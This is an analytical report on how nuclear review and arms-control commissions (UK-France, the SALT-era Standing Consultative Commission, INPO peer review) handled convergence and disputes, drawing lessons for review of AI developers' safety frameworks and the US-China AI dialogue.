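On 2 March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron proposed closer nuclear cooperation with European allies. He planned to enlarge the French arsenal, hold joint exercises and perhaps station French nuclear-capable aircraft on partners' territory for limited periods. The UK government welcomed the proposal in its *Statement by the United Kingdom on UK-France nuclear policy and cooperation* (2026). Eight other countries, including Germany and Poland, have responded to the initiative, according to The Insider's *Британские и французские истребители впервые приняли участие в совместных ядерных учениях*.

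In the autumn, British Typhoon fighters joined a French nuclear exercise for the first time. They escorted French Rafales that took off from Saint-Dizier and simulated a nuclear strike over the Mediterranean. The aircraft carried no nuclear weapons, as the Ministry of Defence's *UK-France deepen nuclear defence ties in first joint exercise* explains. The Steering Group then met in London in November and agreed to widen technical cooperation and let each country use the other's trial sites, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-France Nuclear Steering Group Advances Progress* (2026). It also wanted any adversary to know that a threat to either country's vital interests would meet "the combined strength of both forces".

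### Where review became coordination

The 1992 commission was strictly a review. Officials learned about each other's thinking, and neither government ceded any decisions to the other. In the Chequers declaration, the two governments expressed a shared judgment about threats, but each remained free to act on it as it chose. Epure created the first real dependence, because Britain now does some of its warhead work at a facility in France. That dependence is limited to maintaining weapons and does not extend to deciding when to use them.

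This changed in July 2025, when the two governments assigned a joint body to coordinate operations, and the change was put into practice with the 2026 flight over the Mediterranean. Even then, neither country needed the other's consent to use its weapons, so the forces are coordinated but not integrated. France could have flown the same mission with its own escorts.

The next steps could be harder to classify. The IISS listed possibilities from joint exercises to coordinated alert levels and submarine patrols. The most ambitious would be complementary strike plans, in addition to each country's own plan. If Britain relied on French missiles to cover certain targets, part of its strategy would depend on a French decision, although the Prime Minister would still be the only person able to order a British launch. Tertrais warned in 2012 that the more the two countries tie their nuclear futures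 together, the harder either may find it to disarm alone.

This history gives some support to the fear that joint review leads to a loss of control. Both Tertrais and the IISS say the commission's meetings of officials made it easier for the governments to coordinate their forces later. But the commission ran for more than thirty years before they did. Heads of government made that decision in response to events outside the commission, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and at a time when Europeans doubted the American commitment to defend them.

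### What would have converged without a commission

By 2012 British and French policies were much closer than they had been during the Cold War. Tertrais writes that the commission's work may explain "at least partly" why the two countries' public doctrines came to resemble each other. He also credits the political changes at the end of the Cold War.

Tertrais's evidence calls for some caution, because he was an official in the French ministry during the commission's early years and drew partly on his own recollections. Rifkind, who co-chaired the inquiry that published Tertrais's paper, had helped to found the commission. The ministers who told Parliament about an identity of approach were also praising their own governments' work. The commission's papers are closed, so the best available test is to ask what else could have caused each change. Most of the changes below come from Tertrais's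 account.

| What changed | Direction | A cause that needed no commission |
|---|---|---|
| Britain adopted the French phrase "vital interests" and accepted that any nuclear use would be "strategic" | Towards France | The Soviet threat had gone, and with it the main reason for flexible response |
| France accepted that it would use nuclear weapons only "in extreme circumstances of self-defence" | Towards Britain | The International Court of Justice used the phrase in a 1996 opinion |
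| Each cut its arsenal by about half | Together | The end of the Cold War and smaller budgets |
| Each stopped nuclear tests, Britain after 1991 and France after 1996 | Towards a common rule | The American moratorium and talks on a worldwide test ban |
| Britain assigns its nuclear forces to NATO, and France does not | No change | |

Every change in the table has a plausible cause outside the commission, and the timing also makes a large effect from the commission less likely. It first met formally in early 1993. By that July the two leaders had already noted that it had established common concepts, and in November Rifkind declared that the two countries did not differ on any fundamental nuclear question. Governments rarely rewrite a nuclear doctrine in less than a year. The officials more likely found agreement that already existed, as the reported discovery of 1989 suggests. Soames's wording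 fits this, since he said that the work had shown an identity of approach, not created one.

Some convergence happened without a commission. In 1993 Russia dropped the Soviet Union's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Butcher, Nassauer and Young (1998) pointed out in *Nuclear futures* that this gave Russia the same basic policy on first use as NATO. The change hardly made Europe safer, and it shows that two sides' doctrines can converge because one side becomes less restrained.

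Butcher and colleagues were also much more critical of Western doctrine at the time. They argued that France, Britain, the United States and NATO had reduced their arsenals but had not adapted their doctrines to a Europe without a Soviet threat. They were campaigning for disarmament and cared most about whether a state would give up the option of striking first, which neither Britain nor France did. By that measure, six years of comparison had brought the two governments' language closer together without changing either's position on the most important question. A review of safety frameworks could likewise leave two developers using the same terms and keeping the same weak rule.

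Better evidence of the commission's influence is that each country borrowed the other's phrases. Officials who draft papers together pick up each other's language, whereas a country that was only adapting to the end of the Cold War would have had no particular reason to adopt its neighbour's. The commission also best explains the Chequers declaration. Before Major and Chirac could say in public that they saw no threat to one country's vital interests that would not also threaten the other's, each needed to know roughly what the other counted as vital, and their officials had been asking about this in the commission. Civil servants would normally want to check such a declaration first, though two leaders could conceivably make one on instinct.

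Most of the convergence between British and French doctrine would probably have happened without the commission, because the same events affected two forces of similar size. The two governments would have understood less of the reasoning behind each other's policies, and the 1995 declaration might have come later or been vaguer. The differences that rested on outside commitments would have remained either way. After three decades of talks, France is still outside NATO's Nuclear Planning Group and Britain still depends on the United States for its missiles.

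### The Vienna seminars

Adversaries have more reason both to compare doctrines and to conceal them. The most ambitious attempt took place in Vienna in January and February 1990, when the 35 members of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, including all of NATO, the Soviet Union and its allies, and Europe's neutral states, held a three-week seminar on military doctrine. Colin Powell, the most senior American officer, and Mikhail Moiseyev, the head of the Soviet General Staff, both spoke. Their staffs had planned for decades to fight each other, and now they explained those plans to the other side.

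Delegations mainly discussed conventional forces, describing how their doctrines shaped the structure of their armies, their exercises and their budgets. Listeners could check each doctrine against these details, which is a stronger test than reading the doctrine alone. For example, an army that claims to be defensive but trains for deep attacks contradicts itself. An AI developer would do the equivalent by presenting its framework alongside its budget for safety testing and the record of its past releases.

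In July 1990, months after the seminar, NATO leaders declared that nuclear weapons would become weapons of last resort. In November the seminar's participants, now 34 states because East and West Germany had united, adopted the Vienna Document, under which they exchange information on their forces every year and can ask each other to explain unusual military activity. Most of the causes of these changes lie outside the seminar. The Warsaw Pact had announced a defensive doctrine in 1987, and had itself proposed that the two alliances compare doctrines. In 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev had promised large cuts in Soviet forces. Communist governments had fallen across eastern Europe by the time the generals reached Vienna. The seminar let each side hear the other explain a change that was under way, and perhaps made that change easier to believe.

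By the second seminar, in October 1991, the Warsaw Pact had been dissolved since July, and the Soviet Union would dissolve two months later. The governments had designed the format to compare two doctrines, and one was disappearing along with the state that held it. The organisation's members revived the seminars in 1998 and held more every few years, but Russia stopped supplying its annual military data under the Vienna Document in 2023. The exchange had worked while Moscow wanted to reassure its neighbours, but it gave them no way to make Moscow continue.

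### The five nuclear powers

The P5 began meeting as a group in 2009 and published their joint glossary in 2015, after several years of work led by China. Most of its entries cover subjects such as treaties, inspections and nuclear materials, where accepted definitions often already existed. Doctrinal terms were harder to agree on, and the five states left much of that work for a second phase.

A glossary helps with translation but does not restrain governments. Five governments can agree on what "first use" means and still disagree about whether they would ever use nuclear weapons first. China has ruled it out, and the other four have kept the option. The agreed definition does make that disagreement clear, and a first meeting of AI developers could clarify their differences over "High" and "Critical" in the same way.

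The exchanges that followed have not made the five doctrines more alike. Russia was taking part in the group's meetings when it widened its conditions for nuclear use in November 2024. The other four could learn of the change without the meetings, because Vladimir Putin had announced it on television about two months earlier. Diplomats may have used the talks to ask what the new wording meant, which would be a benefit, but the public record does not show whether they did or whether Russia gave a useful answer.

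The group's statements have also been a poor guide to what its members will do. In January 2022 the five leaders jointly affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Less than two months later, Russia invaded Ukraine and accompanied the war with nuclear threats. The meetings have continued, mostly at a lower level, and France took over the chair from Britain in September 2026. The group has kept a channel open between governments that agree on little else, but there is not much sign that any of them has changed its doctrine as a result.

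These exchanges had no way to settle accusations of rule-breaking, since the participants had agreed on very few rules. However, the United States and the Soviet Union had arms treaty rules to apply when they discussed compliance in the Standing Consultative Commission.

### The US-China dialogue on AI

The newest dialogue between adversaries is about AI. Chinese and American officials met once on the subject in Geneva in May 2024, but no regular series followed. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that they started again in September 2026, during trade negotiations in the United States. When President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue on risks and benefits, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

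The US and Chinese governments did not agree on what to call the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces their two announcements, which match closely except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese government wrote "AI". Trump said that Xi seemed to like the new name. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The disagreement matters little if both names mean the same technology, but it would matter more if one side later argued that an ordinary AI system fell outside a dialogue about superintelligence.

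The lack of an agreed meaning for "incident" is a more serious gap. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether the word covers a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. He suggested an AI agent's break-in to websites in the other country as a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in that did no damage would lead to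 a call under Triolo's trigger but might go unreported if the governments concentrate on harm as Chan expected.

In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader plan, saying the two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such an exchange would be closer to comparing safety frameworks than anything else the two governments have announced. It would also be the part of the plan most likely to involve a trade-off between transparency and security, because a rival can learn what to look for from a good test for dangerous abilities.

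Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should never take major military action on its own, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping the technology under human control but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted.

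Xi and President Joe Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers many more decisions, but it is based on one side's description of a conversation. At Chequers, by contrast, the two leaders issued a single text after their officials had been meeting for more than two years.

The dialogue depends on the wider US-Chinese relationship in a way that the Franco-British commission never did. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng lead both the trade negotiations and the AI talks, so a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt both. The dialogue has already survived some strain, since the leaders met in Shenzhen despite Washington tightening its controls on Chinese access to AI chips that week. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, said that the modest results of September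 might be close to the most the relationship would allow, but he still thought that talking could help each government understand the risks.

The American and Chinese governments set the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's 聯合新聞網. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. If the officials take that up, the American side will largely be describing tests and thresholds that private companies chose and can change without asking the government.

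## How arms control commissions handled disputes between adversaries

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements on nuclear weapons after negotiations known as SALT. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for those missiles. Article XIII of the ABM Treaty created a permanent body, the Standing Consultative Commission, to consider whether each side was complying.

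### How the commission worked

Neither agreement let either side send inspectors into the other country. Each side relied on its own satellites, radars and other sensors, which the treaty called national technical means. According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, the two governments also promised not to interfere with each other's sensors or deliberately hide things from them.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) is the fullest public account of the commission. It is the declassified record of a secret hearing with the first two American commissioners, Sidney Graybeal and Robert Buchheim, and includes a State Department report on the complaints either side had raised by July 1979.

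Under the treaty, the commission was to consider questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". It could also agree on procedures for destroying weapons, discuss amendments and propose further limits. Buchheim said its members spent only a small fraction of their time on complaints and most of the rest on procedures.

Each government appointed a commissioner, a deputy, two secretaries and as many advisers as it wanted. Graybeal had analysed foreign missiles at the CIA for fourteen years, and the American deputies were generals or admirals. The delegations met in Geneva at least twice a year, usually alternating between the two countries' missions, and either side could call an extra session. The first eight sessions lasted about two to eleven weeks, according to the dates in the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976).

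The two commissioners took turns chairing the commission. It had no neutral member to break a deadlock, and it could not rule that either side had broken the treaty. *SCC: Neglected Arms Control Tool*, a 1985 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, pointed out that the commission also could not impose sanctions. A government unhappy with an answer could accept it, retaliate or leave the treaty.

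The President, not the American commissioner, decided which complaints to raise in Geneva. Intelligence analysts reported anything suspicious to a working group from several agencies, which set out the facts and options for him.

On the first day of each session, the two sides reported which weapons they had dismantled. American analysts estimated the contents of the Soviet report beforehand. In 1975 they expected the Soviets to report six new submarine launchers above a ceiling that, once exceeded, required dismantling elsewhere. The Soviets reported 23, and the analysts checked and found the figure correct. The declaration gave the Americans information their own sensors had missed, but they could believe it only because they could check it.

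### A dispute the commission settled

The Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union up to 950 missile launchers on submarines, but each one above 740, the ceiling in that episode, had to replace an older launcher on land or at sea. The agreement did not specify how to dismantle the old launchers or how quickly, so the commission wrote detailed rules, which took effect in July 1974. The Soviets had to begin dismantling an old launcher when the new submarine left port for sea trials and finish within four months. The dismantling had to be thorough enough that restoring the old launcher would take longer than building a new one. Graybeal estimated that the Americans obtained about 80 percent of what they had first asked for.

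By early 1976 the Soviets had 51 launchers to dismantle, and the Americans could see that the Soviets would miss the deadline. The Americans decided to complain, but before they did, the Soviet delegation admitted that work on 41 launchers was late, explained why and promised to finish by 1 June. The Americans demanded that no more submarines with replacement missiles begin sea trials before then, and the Soviets agreed. According to the State Department, the Soviets met both conditions.

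The columnist Jack Anderson gave a much less flattering account in September 1979. He cited CIA documents to argue that the Soviets had exceeded the limit, and claimed that they had lied in June, since they did not scrap the launchers until October. Graybeal denied that the Soviets had exceeded the limit, but the censors removed part of his explanation. Raymond McCrory of the CIA said the agency had no evidence that the Soviets ever had more working launchers than the agreement allowed. The State Department conceded "minor procedural discrepancies" at some sites. These accounts could be consistent if the Soviets had disabled the launchers by June but had not completed every step of the demolition.

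Graybeal still described the missed deadline as a clear violation of the commission's procedures, and the only violation he knew of. Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether it also broke the agreement. McCrory would not say, but Graybeal answered that the procedures were legally binding.

Without the commission's four-month rule, the two sides could have argued indefinitely about what counted as late. Its private meetings also let the Soviets admit a failure and accept a temporary restriction without a public confrontation. But this was a relatively easy case, because the Soviets did not dispute the facts and could correct the problem by finishing work they had already started.

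### The other complaints of the 1970s

The United States raised eight complaints by 1979. The State Department's report describes these outcomes:

| What the Americans questioned | What happened |
|---|---|
| New silos of an unfamiliar design | The Soviets said they were launch-control posts, and American intelligence came to agree |
| Growing concealment of weapons programmes | The growth had apparently stopped by early 1975 |
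| The SS-19, much larger than the missile it replaced | The two sides moved the issue to the SALT II negotiations, and the Soviets kept the missile |
| An air-defence radar that appeared to track ballistic missiles | The Soviets denied a violation, and the activity soon stopped |
| An inaccurate report about dismantled test launchers | The Americans asked for more care in future |
| A new radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula | The two sides agreed which Soviet sites counted as test ranges |
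| Late dismantling of old launchers | The Soviets admitted the delay and caught up |
| A net over a missile silo at a test range | The Soviets said the rule did not apply, but removed the net |

The Soviets changed their behaviour over the air-defence radar and the net without conceding anything. Private talks made this easier, since nobody had to announce who had won. But the timing does not prove that the radar complaint stopped the tracking, because the Soviets may have finished their tests.

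The Soviets raised six complaints of their own. Graybeal considered only one legitimate, about large shelters that American crews put over missile silos during building work, which blocked the view from Soviet satellites. The Americans insisted that the shelters only protected against the weather, but they cut their size by almost half after 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979. Buchheim said that discussion of complaints covered each side's conduct about equally, because the Soviets insisted on it. Some of the Soviet complaints were probably meant to balance the American ones, but the Americans also had to explain their own conduct, and they changed a practice they considered legal.

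The SS-19 was the one serious failure on the list. American negotiators had wanted to stop the Soviets from replacing "light" missiles with much larger ones, but could not get them to agree on a maximum size. On the last day of the talks, the Americans announced that they would treat any missile significantly larger than the biggest existing light one as "heavy". The Soviets had made clear they did not accept this. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) put the old SS-11's volume at 69 cubic metres and the SS-19's at about 100.

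The text the Soviets had accepted limited silos instead of missiles, and it allowed silo dimensions to grow by 10 to 15 percent. Increasing both depth and diameter by 15 percent would increase a silo's volume by 52 percent (1.15³ ≈ 1.52). Some Americans argued that only one dimension was supposed to grow. When the Americans raised the SS-19 in early 1975, the commission had no agreed definition to apply. SALT II later made the SS-19 the upper limit for light missiles, so the Soviets got the size they wanted.

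Buchheim overstated the commission's record when he wrote that in every case the Soviets had stopped the practice or new information had removed the concern. Graybeal explained the problem better when he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that unilateral statements bind nobody and that silence does not mean agreement. Such statements could even backfire, as when the Americans announced that using a radar for safety at a test range would not count as a forbidden test, and the Soviets cited this exception to defend their use of an air-defence radar.

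### A dispute the commission did not settle

In July 1983 American intelligence detected an enormous radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outward, because a large radar far inland might help guide a nationwide missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar was almost 3,000 miles from the Soviet Union's northeastern border, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

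Richard Ellis, the American commissioner, told his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that the radar violated the treaty. The Soviets answered that it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted anywhere. The dispute was therefore about the radar's purpose, which was harder to establish from a photograph than its location. A classified American report concluded that the radar could not track space launches, according to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*.

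The commission had handled questions about radars before. In 1978 the Soviets asked whether new American early-warning radars could support a nationwide defence, and the Americans replied with technical information that the Soviets noted. The American explanation was consistent with the radars' location on the edge of the United States, whereas the Soviet explanation for Krasnoyarsk did not fit what the Americans could see. The Krasnoyarsk radar was also inland, which no change of procedure could fix.

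The argument went on outside the commission for years. The Soviets at first demanded that the United States dismantle its radars in Greenland and England in return. They stopped construction in October 1987. In July 1988 Viktor Karpov, who had been the first Soviet deputy commissioner, offered to dismantle the station without mentioning the other radars, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported. He still denied any violation.

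American officials were meanwhile considering whether to call the radar a "material breach", a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Such a finding would have given Washington legal grounds to suspend or end the treaty. The U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1* includes a National Security Council paper on the question.

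That August the two governments held the review that the treaty required every five years. Afterwards the U.S. delegation (1988) complained that the Soviets would correct their violations only if the United States met "unacceptable demands". The USSR delegation (1988) responded that the American case was based on assumptions, but said it was willing to dismantle the equipment as a sign of goodwill.

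Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, also proposed turning the station into an international space centre, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Alternatively, the Soviets offered to dismantle it if both countries agreed not to leave the ABM Treaty for a set period. The Americans did not want to make concessions for the removal of something they considered illegal. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* said that the dispute had become a matter of "face", with the Americans determined to extract a confession that the Soviets were just as determined not to make.

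The Soviets gave way in September 1989, when Mikhail Gorbachev wrote to President George H. W. Bush that they would remove the station without conditions. On 23 October, Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar, which he compared to an Egyptian pyramid, "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty", and that the leadership had needed four years to sort out the matter (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, 1989). Demolition began in May 1990, nearly seven years after the Americans had detected the radar.

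The commission gave the Americans a place to deliver the complaint, but it did not produce the outcome. Washington had refused to conclude a treaty on strategic weapons while the radar stood, and the Soviets wanted that treaty. They also had new leaders who were willing to admit what their predecessors had done. The commissioners controlled neither factor, and the public record does not show which mattered more.

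### Critics and defenders

Critics of the commission within the Reagan administration argued that it was useless against deliberate cheating. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, said that it was a technical forum for ambiguities while "the problem is violations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. His superior, Caspar Weinberger, described it in 1985 as a diplomatic carpet under which the United States had swept Soviet violations. President Reagan told Congress that the Soviets had not corrected their conduct despite extensive exchanges in the commission (The American Presidency Project, *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*).

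Defenders blamed the administration for the deadlock. A former official of the US arms control agency claimed in the Los Angeles Times' *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record* that Weinberger had ordered Ellis to accuse the Soviets and had forbidden him to explore disputed practices with them. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* similarly found that the administration heavily downplayed the commission from 1981 to 1985. But Reagan told Congress that the commission still discussed compliance in detail at its sessions, though the delegations could have done so without trying very hard to settle anything.

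The radar's history weakens the claim that the Reagan administration caused the problem. The Soviets began building it around 1979, when the commission was active and its American members were telling the Senate how well it worked. If the Soviets expected the commission to embarrass them, they started anyway. However, the history also does not support the charge that the commission hid violations, since American officials denounced the radar almost as soon as they found it.

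Secrecy caused problems in less prominent cases. The commission's rules prohibited either side from publishing the proceedings without the other's consent. Buchheim believed this made the discussions more candid, and Graybeal thought it kept outsiders from declaring every ambiguity a violation. Muskie objected that the public tends to believe a specific accusation over a general assurance that all is well. The American government tried to reduce the problem by telling six congressional committees about any understandings reached in Geneva, though it did not give them the minutes. It also published a report on compliance in 1978, over Soviet objections.

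Adversaries had good reason to check facts before making public accusations. In 1975 some Americans suspected that the Soviets were blinding US satellites with lasers. Analysts found that the light had come from large fires along broken gas pipelines. The US government never raised the matter with the Soviets, and later told reporters what had happened.

In 1987 Reagan was less cautious and said the Soviets had probably exceeded a limit on underground nuclear tests. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, recalled that three American agencies had supported the charge and three had opposed it. They disagreed mainly about how geology affected estimates of an explosion's size. Measurements at the Soviet test site in 1988 helped settle the question, and the United States dropped the charge in 1990. Hafemeister was not neutral, since he had opposed the charge as an official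 at the time, but its withdrawal supports his account.

The commission's defenders have the better case on the disputes of the 1970s. Officials presented that record to win support for SALT II, but even the sceptical Heritage Foundation thought it implausible that about 150 disputed silos were an illegal missile programme. Several of the disputes were minor, and nobody can show that any would have become a crisis without the commission. Still, the commission gave both governments better information and a way to correct mistakes.

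The critics were right that the commission could not deal with a large violation that a government refused to admit. *Improving the Utility and Effectiveness of the Standing Consultative Commission* (Graybeal and Krepon, 1988) acknowledged that unresolved disputes had contributed to Reagan's decision in May 1986 to stop observing the SALT limits. Only governments could punish cheating, as the United States did with that decision. Hafemeister added that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a clear violation but had no military significance for shooting down American missiles. The political damage to the Soviets far outweighed any military value the radar had.

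### Admirals, inspectors and a commission that stopped meeting

The Incidents at Sea Agreement, also signed in May 1972, dealt with American and Soviet warships and aircraft that harassed each other. It prohibited simulated attacks and required ships to avoid collisions and signal their intentions. Navy delegations met every year to review incidents, often with photographs and film. Both crews had usually witnessed what happened, so this evidence was easier to share than secret satellite images. Admirals on both sides also had a professional interest in keeping their ships and sailors safe. The reviews continued through the worst tensions of the early 1980s.

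But the admirals could not resolve every dispute. In February 1988 Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about the right to pass through Soviet territorial waters. The navies could discuss safe manoeuvring, but the legal question needed a political decision. Shevardnadze and US Secretary of State James Baker signed a common interpretation of the law at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in September 1989. At the same meeting, Shevardnadze told Baker that the Soviets would dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar.

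Argentina and Brazil allow each other much more access. In 1991 they founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to verify that neither was diverting nuclear material to weapons. Each country's inspectors visit the other's facilities, and the agency's governing commission has two members from each country. The International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects the facilities and reaches its own conclusions, so other countries don't have to trust two neighbours to judge each other fairly.

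ABACC shows that former rivals can inspect each other for decades without giving up control of their nuclear programmes. It offers less evidence about how to handle a serious dispute, because the agency has never publicly accused Argentina or Brazil of diverting material. The two governments had also begun to trust each other before they founded it, and their presidents had visited each other's sensitive nuclear plants in 1987 and 1988.

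New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year and set up the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which was supposed to meet at least twice a year. The commission worked on practical problems, including Russian complaints that inspectors had no way to confirm whether some American launchers could no longer carry nuclear weapons.

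Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and the commission last met in October 2021. In November 2022 Russia postponed a session in Cairo on restarting inspections, and blamed American support for Ukraine. In January 2023 the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty by refusing both inspections and a meeting of the commission. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation the next month, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without another session.

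The commission could not resolve a dispute about its own meetings because Russia would not attend them. By refusing, Russia also lost the usual forum for its own complaints about American launchers. New START had more detailed rules and far more intrusive checks than the SALT agreements, but these could not keep the commission working once US-Russian relations had collapsed.

### What success depended on

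The most important condition for settling disputes was that both governments wanted to keep the agreement. Graybeal expected the Soviets to stop disputes from undermining SALT for as long as they considered it useful. Their interest in keeping the agreement explains their prompt admission about the old launchers better than any power the commission had. At Krasnoyarsk, keeping good relations required the Soviet leadership to confess publicly and give up a giant installation, and for years it refused.

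Each side also needed a way to check the other's answers. They could count launchers well by satellite, but satellites were less useful for judging what a radar was for. AI developers have no comparable way to observe a rival's unreleased models or internal training. A commission of developers would therefore depend much more on what its members chose to disclose, unless they also agreed to give outsiders access.

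Technical staff mattered because many disputes depended on details that diplomats could not judge alone, such as whether a dismantled silo was beyond repair. Experts can disagree too, as they did over underground tests, and political leaders may choose the interpretation they prefer. Privacy let experts ask awkward questions and let governments change course quietly. This privacy was safer when people outside the delegations, such as the congressional committees, could also learn the results.

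Finally, both sides needed to have accepted the rule in dispute. Graybeal warned against making every rule too precise, because an exact limit on forbidden tests would invite the other side to design a test just outside it. But in the SS-19 dispute, the two sides disagreed about the limit itself, which the United States had stated and the Soviet Union had not accepted. AI developers' safety frameworks are closer to that American statement about heavy missiles than to a treaty, because a developer's rivals have not agreed to the terms of its framework. If one developer accused another of crossing a threshold that appeared only in the accuser's framework, the accused could reply that it had never accepted that threshold.

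## What studies of industry peer review and auditing found

Governments publish little about what their commissions achieve, but power plants and factories report their shutdowns, accidents and emissions. Researchers can therefore track how these changed after companies began reviewing each other or hiring auditors. The evidence below comes from nuclear operators, American chemical companies, and a randomised trial of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

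### How nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American nuclear plant operators responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that they fund. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had traditionally left the management of plants to their owners, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, and INPO largely filled that gap. Its first chief executive was a retired admiral from the nuclear navy, whose safety record the operators hoped to match.

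INPO evaluates each plant about every two years. The team first studies the plant's records, including those of equipment failures and unplanned shutdowns. Then around twenty people, some from INPO and others on loan from other operators, spend about two weeks on site. They watch crews in the control room and a simulator, follow maintenance jobs, interview staff, and compare what they find with INPO's written standards. Managers can dispute the facts during the visit. Afterwards the plant receives a list of weaknesses and a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Its managers must explain how they will fix the problems, and the next team checks whether they did.

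INPO shares the grade with people who can act on it but not with the public. The company's chief executive hears the results in person, and INPO's president has also shown chief executives the scores of each other's plants at an annual meeting. NRC staff can read the evaluations, and the grade affects a plant's premiums from an insurer that the operators jointly own. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reported testimony by Jim Ellis, then INPO's head, that in its first 15 years the institute persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had resolved specific safety problems. About 13,000 experts had taken part in reviews by 2010, and many took better techniques back to their own workplaces.

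After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, operators around the world founded a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Its teams, often drawn from several countries, also spend a few weeks at a plant and report confidentially to the plant's management. Before 2011, a plant could go six years between reviews. WANO had no single regulator or insurer behind it, so it relied mostly on persuasion and embarrassment.

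### Rees's argument

In *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO's first years and concluded that self-regulation had worked surprisingly well. He called the system "communitarian regulation". The title refers to the risk the operators shared, since another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. They also shared financial risk, because American law requires the operators of all the other reactors to contribute to the compensation if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers.

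Rees did not think peer pressure worked alone. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite his later description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Rees also noted that the industry had few companies and that government regulation limited competition between them.

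Philadelphia Electric, the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, made major changes only after the regulator, the NRC, closed the plant. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect on the company. The NRC closed it in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent Philadelphia Electric a scathing letter about its management, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

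### What the nuclear figures can prove

American nuclear plants improved greatly after 1979. Ellis testified that a typical reactor produced about 63% of its maximum possible output in the 1980s and about 91% by 2010. The average reactor went from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none, and workers' routine radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level.

Every American operator joined INPO, so there is no group of similar plants without peer review for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and crews gained experience with reactors that had been new in the 1970s. From the late 1990s, specialist reactor operators bought many plants, and they earned more when those plants kept running. Some weak plants closed for good, which raised the industry average. INPO probably contributed to the improvement, because its reviews dealt directly with training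 and operating practice, but nobody can say how much.

These figures also measure reliable operation better than they measure the risk of a disaster. American operators accumulated roughly 3,000 reactor-years between 1980 and 2010 without another meltdown. The chance of such a record was 74% if the risk of a meltdown was 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and still 30% if the risk was four times as high. The record therefore can't distinguish a very safe industry from a much less safe one that was lucky.

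Reviewers can also miss a serious defect. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had developed over several years despite regular evaluations by INPO and inspections by the NRC.

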